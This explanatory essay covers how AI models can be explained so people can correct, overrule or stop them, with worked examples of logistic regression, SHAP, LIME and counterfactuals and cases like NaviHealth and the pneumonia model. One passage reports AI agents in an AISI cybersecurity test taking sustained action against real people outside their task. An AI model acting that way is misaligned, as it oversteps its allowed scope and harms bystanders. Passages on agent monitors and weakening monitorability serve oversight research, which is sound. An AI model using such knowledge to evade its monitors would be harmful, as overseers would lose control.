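# Explaining AI models so that people can control them, and whether the law should require it

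## What it means to explain an AI model

Explaining an AI model means telling a person, truthfully and in terms they can follow, why the model produced an output. A bank customer may want to know why a model turned down her loan. An engineer may want to know why a model with access to the company's servers deleted a file. Computer scientists call the study of such questions explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. Legislators have taken an interest because explanations could help people control models. Someone who knows why a model gave an answer may be better able to correct it, overrule it or shut the model down. It is not clear that explanations help in this way, and the answer may differ between the small models that score loan applicants and the very large ones that write text and operate computers.

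### Written programs and trained models

A conventional program follows instructions its programmers wrote. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, ran on rules that people had written, and it could list the rules it had used to reach a diagnosis. If a rule was wrong, someone could find and correct it.

To build an AI model, developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a procedure that changes them until the model produces good outputs on a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules that the trained model follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, describes people as specifying how a model learns but not what it learns.

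With few parameters this does little harm to understanding. The American credit-scoring firm FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the firm gives readability as a reason for that choice. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum, z, into a probability. With three inputs and invented weights, it might look like this:

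z = 2.0 − 0.9 × (late payments) − 3.0 × (debt ratio) + 0.1 × (average age of accounts, in years)

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.5 and accounts that average four years gets z = 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.9, and so a probability of 29%. If the lender requires at least 60%, she does not get the loan. Without the late payments, z would be 0.9 and the probability 71%, so she would get it. Anyone can check this with a pocket calculator, and a dozen inputs would make the sum longer but no harder.

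A neural network repeats the same sort of arithmetic many times. Each of its units, or "neurons", takes in some numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of a network that processes images might pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training finds these intermediate patterns, and they come without labels. This is the main difference from the credit score, where a reader knows what "late payments" means. A neuron in the middle of a network receives only the outputs of other neurons. Demichelis (2024) writes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that if neuron 456 holds the number 0.42, nobody can know what the 0.42 means.

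A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots and software agents, has billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the number of computations behind each word in the billions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened making such a model to growing a plant, because the grower sets the conditions but does not control the exact structure. A model's makers can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication and still not know why it produced one word rather than another. They can also fail to notice that it has learned the wrong thing. Demichelis cites an image system that drew a human arm whenever people asked it for a dumbbell. No line of its code mentioned arms, but the dumbbells in its training photographs all had someone holding them.

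### Four terms that come apart

Researchers don't agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. Demichelis reserves "explainability" for accounts as unambiguous as mathematics, and concludes that neural networks will never have it. Anyone who drafts a rule therefore has to define the terms in it.

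Explainability usually concerns a model's outputs and the people who receive them. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, defines it as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally and how far people can understand it. Transparency, as lawyers and campaigners mostly use the word, is how much of the code, parameters, data and documentation outsiders may see. Monitorability is how well people or other software can judge an AI system's conduct from its actions, its outputs and any reasoning text it writes.

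If a lender publishes its neural network online, with the code and all the parameters, the network is about as transparent as it can be. A refused applicant can download it, enter her own data and reproduce her refusal exactly, but neither she nor anyone else can interpret the network. Publication doesn't make it more explainable either, because the file contains no reason that the lender could give her. Outsiders can still monitor at least some of the network's behavior. A newspaper could run ten thousand made-up applications through it, for example, and discover that it rejects nearly everyone from one district. A secret scorecard with twelve lines, by contrast, is fully understood by the lender's staff but hidden from the public.

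The gap between monitoring and understanding matters more for AI agents. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that cannot read French gets nothing from truthful reasoning written in French. The definition also does not require the written reasoning to match the model's internal computation, as long as the warning signs appear in it.

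The language model DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over repeated passes, whereas most models write one piece after another. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that it was harder to reconstruct how DiffusionGemma arrives at an output than how a conventional model does. But DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, the conventional model from which it derives.

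The phrase "algorithmic transparency" has several meanings. Engels and colleagues use it for the ability to reconstruct how a model reached its output. Lipton uses it for understanding the training procedure, for example being able to prove that training will settle on a single solution. In policy debates it often means only disclosure. A statute that required algorithmic transparency without defining it could mean any of these.

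### One decision or the whole model

"Your two late payments took 1.8 off your score, and without them you would have passed" explains one decision, while the formula explains the model. This formula is so short that anyone who has it can work out the explanation for a decision. With a large network, explaining the model and explaining a decision become separate tasks, and an explanation of one output may hold for that output only. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. The map may look quite different after a change to a single pixel.

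Explanations of single decisions can also miss faults that examining the whole model would reveal. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care first, it would have withheld from asthmatics the treatment that produced the pattern. Someone who reads the model's whole rule can find this fault, but a doctor who sees reasons for one patient at a time might miss it, at least until one of those patients has asthma.

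Developers can get an explanation of either kind in two ways. They can build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning simple enough for people to read and follow its rule. Under Lipton's strict version of this test, a person must be able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Alternatively, developers can build whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain it, which is called post hoc explanation. Its advantage is that the model loses no accuracy. Lipton observes that people explain themselves in much the same way, since for all anyone knows, we make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

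A model described as "interpretable by design" can still be hard to interpret. A decision tree with thousands of branches is harder to follow than a small neural network, and even a short formula can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that gives some input words more weight than others. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflected how the model reached its answers.

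### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge weighs a reason that played no part in the prediction and never learns the real one. Institutions also give plausible but unfaithful explanations for decisions made by people. Lipton points to university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often covered for racial or gender discrimination.

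Users may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful, as a thought experiment from the same paper by Jacovi and Goldberg suggests. A tool highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better with the tool than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't help either, since anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and not need one.

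Researchers rely on indirect tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or they check that near-identical inputs with the same output receive near-identical explanations. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating them as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation that simplifies the model can be completely faithful, because simplifying loses information and the loss will always show on some inputs. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. If they are right, post hoc methods cannot fully satisfy a law that flatly requires "the true reason", but requiring only an "understandable" reason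 would allow explanations that are plausible and unfaithful.

### Who receives the explanation

Whether an explanation is enough also depends on who receives it. Five kinds of recipient come up repeatedly, and an explanation that serves one can be useless to another.

The affected person, such as the refused applicant, needs the reasons in her own case, in enough detail to correct a wrong entry in her file or dispute the decision. Lipton argues that to dispute it, she needs an explanation consisting of claims that somebody could show to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are.

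The operator is the person who works with the model's output, such as a loan officer, a doctor, or an employee who supervises a software agent. Operators need to know whether to accept a particular output, question it, or step in. A warning that the current case is unlike anything in the training data probably helps them more than a general explanation of the model.

Developers look for faults to repair and can handle technical detail, though less well than one might assume. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reviews evidence that data scientists typically run several explanation methods on the same model. When the methods disagree, they have no reliable way to choose and rely partly on intuition. If developers are the only recipients, the same company also produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it.

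Auditors examine a model they did not build, and they need enough material to contradict the people who did. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve advised banks to document their data sources, design choices and assumptions, and to give independent teams enough standing to mount an "effective challenge". Auditors of AI agents have other things to look for. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in May 2026, mentions auditing models for worrying tendencies before release and investigating incidents afterwards. Both tasks require records of what the system did and, where possible, of what went on inside it.

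A regulator has to establish whether a firm has complied with a rule across thousands of decisions, and it seldom needs the reason for a single output. It needs evidence that it can compare between firms and that its own staff can assess. BIS urges financial regulators to invest in their staff's ability to assess this evidence.

### Where the demand came from

American law required lenders to give reasons for their decisions long before they commonly used algorithms. Congress banned discrimination in credit in 1974, and the Senate argued in 1976 that creditors who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Lawmakers also hoped that applicants would learn how to fix errors or improve their credit. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which some scholars read as giving people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions.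 That same year, Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". The newest demand for explanation concerns AI systems that act on their own, and it comes largely from people who build or test them. Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Some developers now use interpretability techniques to supplement their tests of whether a model behaves as intended, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, AISI found that current oversight methods largely work on today's systems but rely on features, such as reasoning in readable text, that future systems may lack.

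## Deciding what control the explanation should give

A legislator who wants explanations to give people control over a model has to decide who should have that control and what it should let them do. The loan applicant with two late payments wants the lender to reverse one decision. The engineer whose model deleted a file wants to stop the model before it deletes another. An explanation does neither by itself, and the steps that follow can fail for different reasons.

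### From insight to intervention

An explanation improves an outcome only if it is faithful, the person who receives it forms a correct belief about the model, she decides to act on that belief, she has a means of acting, and her action has the effect she intended. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar list from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It requires an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Of these, explanations mainly improve the overseer's knowledge.

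Any of the five links can break while the other four hold. A judge who receives a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score is free to ignore the score, but still weighs the wrong reason. A faithful explanation can also leave people with a false belief. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of pneumonia deaths with a graph for each input, showing exactly how much that input adds to the predicted risk. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero. The heart-rate graph is almost flat across that range, so a doctor who did not know this might conclude that risk does not vary there.

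The decision to act can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, investigated NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth whose algorithm predicts how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home. According to internal documents, case managers in 2023 had to keep their patients' total stays within 1% of the prediction, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 at most. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Some of them already doubted the predictions, so a better explanation would probably have changed little. UnitedHealth denies that it gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care, and says that medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria. Overseers may also fail to act because each leaves the job to the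 other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found this risk in *Keeping an Eye on AI* when they worked through the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

NaviHealth's case managers also had little power to change decisions. They could only recommend a longer stay to a physician reviewer, and those who spoke to STAT said that most such requests failed. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for powers that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button. An overseer who has only pseudo-options bears responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome. Removing people's power to change the outcome may therefore weaken the earlier links too, though the finding concerns what participants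 felt, not what they knew.

People may be unable to correct a model's mistakes even when they can read the relevant information inside it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged only 65 of the 144. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time (an AUC of 0.98). The researchers then tried to correct the misses by changing those numbers while the model ran, a technique called steering. Their best method recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 that the model had caught, so the model still missed 64. In a second model, built so that people can adjust named medical concepts, steering recovered 17 of 85 misses but lost 25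 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random.

Both models are small, and larger ones may respond differently. A probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to answer, which might be why steering did so little. The same probe could still be useful for another kind of control, such as an alarm that sends the case to a nurse.

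### The levers and the explanations they need

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made. Under this definition, whether an explanation is useful depends on which decisions its recipient can make. The times below are rough and vary with the setting.

| Lever | Who holds it | Explanation it needs | Time available |
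|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and reverse a decision | The affected person, through an appeal | Specific reasons in her own case, which evidence could refute | Days or weeks, before the harm becomes permanent |
| Overrule an output | The operator | Signs that this output is wrong or this case unusual | Seconds to hours, before the output takes effect |
| Refuse or withdraw deployment | The deploying organization or a regulator | Evidence about the whole system, including what nobody understands about it | Weeks before launch, hours or days once harm appears |
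| Repair the data or the model | The developer | The model's overall rule, or a trace from its errors to the training data | Weeks or months |
| Alter the model's internals | A developer with access to the parameters | The internal computation that causes the behavior, confirmed by changing it | Long preparation, then immediate effect |
| Stop the model while it runs | The operator or an automatic monitor | A reliable warning sign; the reasons can wait | Before the next harmful action |

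Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight to find patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight to enforce laws and contracts. One person can trigger several of these. For example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report can also tell the developers about the error, and they might find it in a thousand other reports.

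An appeal can come too late to help the patient. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, entered a nursing home in 2019, and NaviHealth's algorithm predicted that she could leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. Ross and Herman report that more than a year passed before a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings. A hospice executive told them that for dying patients "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". Explanations can also come late. A lawyer who represents such patients said she often saw the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, and that the tool does not determine coverage.

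A right to contest a decision does little for people who don't use it, however good the reasons they receive. According to *The AIgorithm That Said No*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, patients and doctors appealed only a small portion of US insurers' denials of advance approval for treatment in 2024, although about 80% of appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal the denials they expect to overturn, so this figure doesn't show that 80% of all denials were wrong.

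An AI agent can do damage before a person has read any explanation, so software is increasingly used to stop it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe monitors, often language models themselves, that review an agent's actions or its written reasoning and block an action before it causes harm. These monitors need evidence that something is wrong, but not a full explanation of why. Even that evidence may become harder to get. In AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

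Usually only the developer can repair a model or change its internals, because most methods for examining a network's internals require its parameters. Outsiders can at best press the developer to make those changes. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites research on accountability that calls for an external forum to judge what a company discloses, and for consequences if the judgment is bad. An auditor who receives an excellent explanation but cannot delay a launch or require a repair is in much the same position as NaviHealth's case managers.

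### Counting the errors that remain

A small calculation shows how much the lever matters. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and reverses a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. The number of errors after the review is

500(1 − d) + 9,500f

| Reviewer | Original errors left | New errors | Total |
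|---|---|---|---|
| No power to reverse | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| d = 40%, f = 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| d = 50%, f = 1% | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| d = 30%, f = 0.5% | 350 | 47.5 | about 398 |

If explanations raise d from 40% to 50% and nothing else changes, they prevent 50 errors. But if they also make the reviewer more suspicious of right decisions, and f rises from 1% to just over 1.5%, the new errors cancel that benefit. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so review does more harm than good whenever f exceeds d/19. For a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors, that limit is about 2.1%.

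The two shares tend to rise and fall together. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers collect clues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. Overseers who settle for weaker evidence catch more real errors but also reverse more good decisions. A firm could push d to 100% by telling its reviewers to reverse everything, but it would then have 9,500 errors. To reduce total errors reliably, an explanation has to help the reviewer tell wrong decisions from right ones. Orgad and colleagues note that explanations have not reliably improved people's performance in earlier studies.

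The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. The cautious reviewer in the last row leaves about three more errors than the reviewer in the second row. She lets 50 more of the model's mistakes stand but wrongly overturns about 48 fewer correct decisions. If the model's mistakes cut off care for patients who need it, while the reviewer's mistakes mean paying for a few unnecessary days of care, most people would prefer the bolder reviewer.

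The value of d depends on all five links in the chain. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, d would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If the reviewer has no power to reverse anything, d is zero and all 500 errors remain, even with perfect explanations. A mandate meant to reduce errors should therefore specify the expected d, the highest acceptable f, and the lever the reviewer must have. Someone also has to determine, independently of the model, which decisions were wrong. Basu and colleagues had three physicians label every case, which is feasible for a sample but probably not for all of a large insurer's decisions.

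### The pneumonia model

Reversing decisions leaves the model as it was, so the next 10,000 decisions will contain about as many errors. Repairing the model can bring the number of errors below 500. The best-known example is the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

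One of the less accurate models consisted of rules that people could read, and it learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, recalled that the team showed this rule to its doctors. The doctors attributed the pattern partly to the aggressive treatment asthmatics received, often in intensive care, and partly to asthmatics noticing breathing trouble early and getting care sooner. Caruana points out that the prediction would have been right for an insurer estimating its costs, but not for a hospital deciding whom to send home. Testing the model's accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because asthmatics did well in those records too.

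The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same thing. The team could fix the asthma problem, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but it could not tell what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy was protective. Because the team had no explanation of the network that would reveal such faults, it refused to use the network on patients. It went ahead instead with readable models such as logistic regression, in which someone could correct the asthma fault by changing one weight.

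Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 attributes each. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Training finds the shape of each f, and a doctor can view it as a graph, or as a heat map if the term combines a pair of variables. The model had 56 such terms and an AUC of 0.857. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.846, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this task. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. An expert could correct this by setting the term to zero or redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease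 and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason, and researchers on the 1990s project had missed both.

This is good evidence that a readable model lets experts find faults they were not looking for. It is weaker evidence for the final link, because the researchers did not report a trial of the repaired model on patients. The graphs also show correlations, and doctors had to work out the cause. The graphs would change if the team retrained the model with different inputs, so deleting a variable is an unreliable repair. The 2015 paper lists removing the asthma variable as one way to fix the neural network, but Caruana wrote in 2017 that removing such variables from the data does not solve the problem. A retrained model could, for instance, pick up some of the same pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 attributes. Large models are also harder to inspect in full.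 The same researchers built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and they discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### Control without explanation

People can control some of what a model does without knowing why it does it. A company can deny a software agent permission to delete files, cap its spending, require human approval for certain actions, or switch it off. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of the paused tests. None of these measures required explaining the agents'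 behavior.

For agents, this is a serious argument against delaying control until models can be interpreted. Limits on permissions work on models nobody understands, and an inspector can check them by trying a forbidden action. They also work when an explanation would be unfaithful, provided the model cannot get around them.

But a limit does not prevent bad actions of a kind it allows. An agent capped at $500 a day can spend $500 on the wrong thing every day. The pneumonia network would have stayed within any sensible permissions when it recommended sending asthmatics home, because its job was to recommend who should go home. Tighter limits also make a system less useful. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so restricting that access can make the tests less realistic.

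An off-switch depends on someone noticing when to use it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as the step that triggers automatic safeguards or human review, and a monitor that misses the warning signs triggers neither. Switching off can itself be dangerous if a patient or a power grid depends on the system. Afterwards, the operator still doesn't know what went wrong or whether it will happen again after a restart, and a person whom the model refused still hasn't been given a reason that she could dispute. Orgad and colleagues suggest that for policy, interpretability should make monitoring and repair cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. The readable pneumonia model does well by that measure because a hospital that distrusted the asthma term could remove it and keep the other 55 terms.

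## Explaining one decision of a scoring model

Nobody can read a neural network, or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, the way doctors read the rules of the pneumonia model. A lender that uses one of these models needs a post hoc method to explain a refusal. The lender can divide the score among the inputs, fit a simpler model that approximates the original for similar applicants, or look for changes to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. These methods explain different things, and the differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand.

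### An invented loan model

The model takes income in thousands of dollars, the number of missed payments, and the debt ratio in percent:

score = 600 + 2 × (income − 30) − 40 × (missed payments) − (debt ratio − 30)

The model takes off another 20 points if the applicant has both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 40%. The lender approves applicants who score 580 or more. An applicant who earns $34,000, has missed one payment and has a debt ratio of 45% scores 600 + 8 − 40 − 15 − 20 = 533, so the lender turns her down.

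The extra 20 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. Interactions are a large part of why big models are hard to explain. When two facts together lower someone's score by 20 points, it is not obvious how much of the loss to attribute to each.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. Its best-known tool is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

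The calculation starts from a baseline case to compare the applicant with. For example, the baseline could be someone with an income of 30, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30, who scores 600. The calculation replaces that person's inputs with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. Raising income from 30 to 34 always adds 8 points. The missed payment takes off 40 points if it comes before the debt ratio, but 60 if it comes after, because it also triggers the 20-point penalty. It comes before the debt ratio in half of the possible orders, so its average effect is −50. The debt ratio takes off either 15 or 35 points, for an average of −25. The three shares add up to −67, which is the gap between 600 and 533.

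In general, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. For the missed payment, the four possible sets give (2/6)(−40) + (1/6)(−40) + (1/6)(−60) + (2/6)(−60) = −50.

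Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only this one has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. These are sensible conditions for a fair division, but they don't guarantee that the shares will help the applicant decide what to do.

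The shares also depend on the baseline. If the lender compares her with someone who has an income of 40, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 25, the result looks different:

| | Baseline 30, 0, 30 | Baseline 40, 0, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 600 | 625 |
| Share of income | +8 | −12 |
| Share of missed payment | −50 | −50 |
| Share of debt ratio | −25 | −30 |
| Applicant's score | 533 | 533 |

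Her income now counts against her instead of for her, though neither the model nor her application has changed. Both columns are correct, because she earns more than the first person and less than the second. In practice SHAP usually compares a case with a sample of the training data. A lender could get one answer by comparing her with all past applicants and another by comparing her with the successful ones, so a share means little to someone who doesn't know the baseline.

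Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Three inputs form 8 sets, but 20 inputs form more than a million, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. To simplify further, it often assumes that inputs vary independently. Income and debt don't, so the software may score combinations that hardly any real applicant has.

### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, ignores baselines and looks at the model's behavior close to the case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives copies that resemble the original more weight. It then fits a short linear formula g to the results, choosing the one that minimizes

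Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for copy z and π(z) is the weight of that copy. A limit on the number of terms keeps the formula short, and its coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose the software varies the loan applicant's income and debt ratio but not her missed payment. If all the copies have debt ratios between 42 and 48, the formula gives 2 points for each extra thousand of income and −1 for each extra point of debt. If the copies' debt ratios are spread evenly from 35 to 55 and all copies count equally, the figure for debt becomes about −2.1, because some copies now fall below the threshold of 40 and the straight line spreads the 20-point penalty over the whole range. She couldn't learn from either figure that lowering her debt ratio from 41 to 40 would raise her score by 21 points.

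Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing users the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the random sampling also adds uncertainty.

Developers have nevertheless used LIME to find real faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that the model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with the asthma rule, high accuracy on data similar to the training data had hidden the problem.

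But a simpler model can reproduce the predictions of a complicated one and give the wrong reason for them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a substitute model can use race even if the original doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

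### Finding what would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a different application that would have succeeded, rather than dividing the score among the factors behind it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. This has become the standard approach in machine learning for explaining decisions to the people they affect, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested it may be appropriate to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

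The loan applicant has several options:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 593 |
| Debt ratio of 18% instead of 45% | 580 |
| Income of $57,500 instead of $34,000 | 580 |
| Debt ratio of 40% and income of $45,000 | 580 |

Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the inputs as little as possible. To find it, the lender has to decide how many points of the debt ratio count as much as a thousand dollars of income, and there is no agreed way to do that. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since some may be more realistic than others. In the last row, lowering the debt ratio to 40 removes the penalty, and a raise of $11,000 is then enough. That may be more realistic than either a 69% raise or cutting the debt ratio by more than half.

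Some changes are useless as advice. The applicant can't go back and make the payment she missed. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes the same point about a person who would have got credit if they were younger. The applicant might be able to cancel some credit cards, and researchers call advice that she can act on recourse. Even good recourse is only reliable while the lender keeps the same model. If the lender retrains it during the two years she spends paying down her debts, she may fall short again.

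Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, which is a big advantage over shares and fitted formulas. The lender enters the altered application and sees whether the model approves it. This involves no approximation and doesn't require looking inside the model. But each counterfactual covers very little. The applicant could not work out from the first three rows of the table that a penalty starts at 40.

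### When the methods disagree

Suppose the applicant receives all three explanations. Her income has a share of −12, LIME gives income a coefficient of +2, and the counterfactual puts the income she needs at $57,500. With the formula, she can see that all three are correct but answer different questions. She earns less than the baseline, an extra $1,000 would add 2 points, and she would need $23,500 more. If the model were opaque, she could not tell whether the explanations differed because they answered different questions or because one of them was wrong.

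In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal under one method and against it under another. The interviewees minded when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but mostly did not mind if only the numbers differed.

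Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each than on COMPAS data with seven inputs, possibly because more inputs can be ranked in more ways. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

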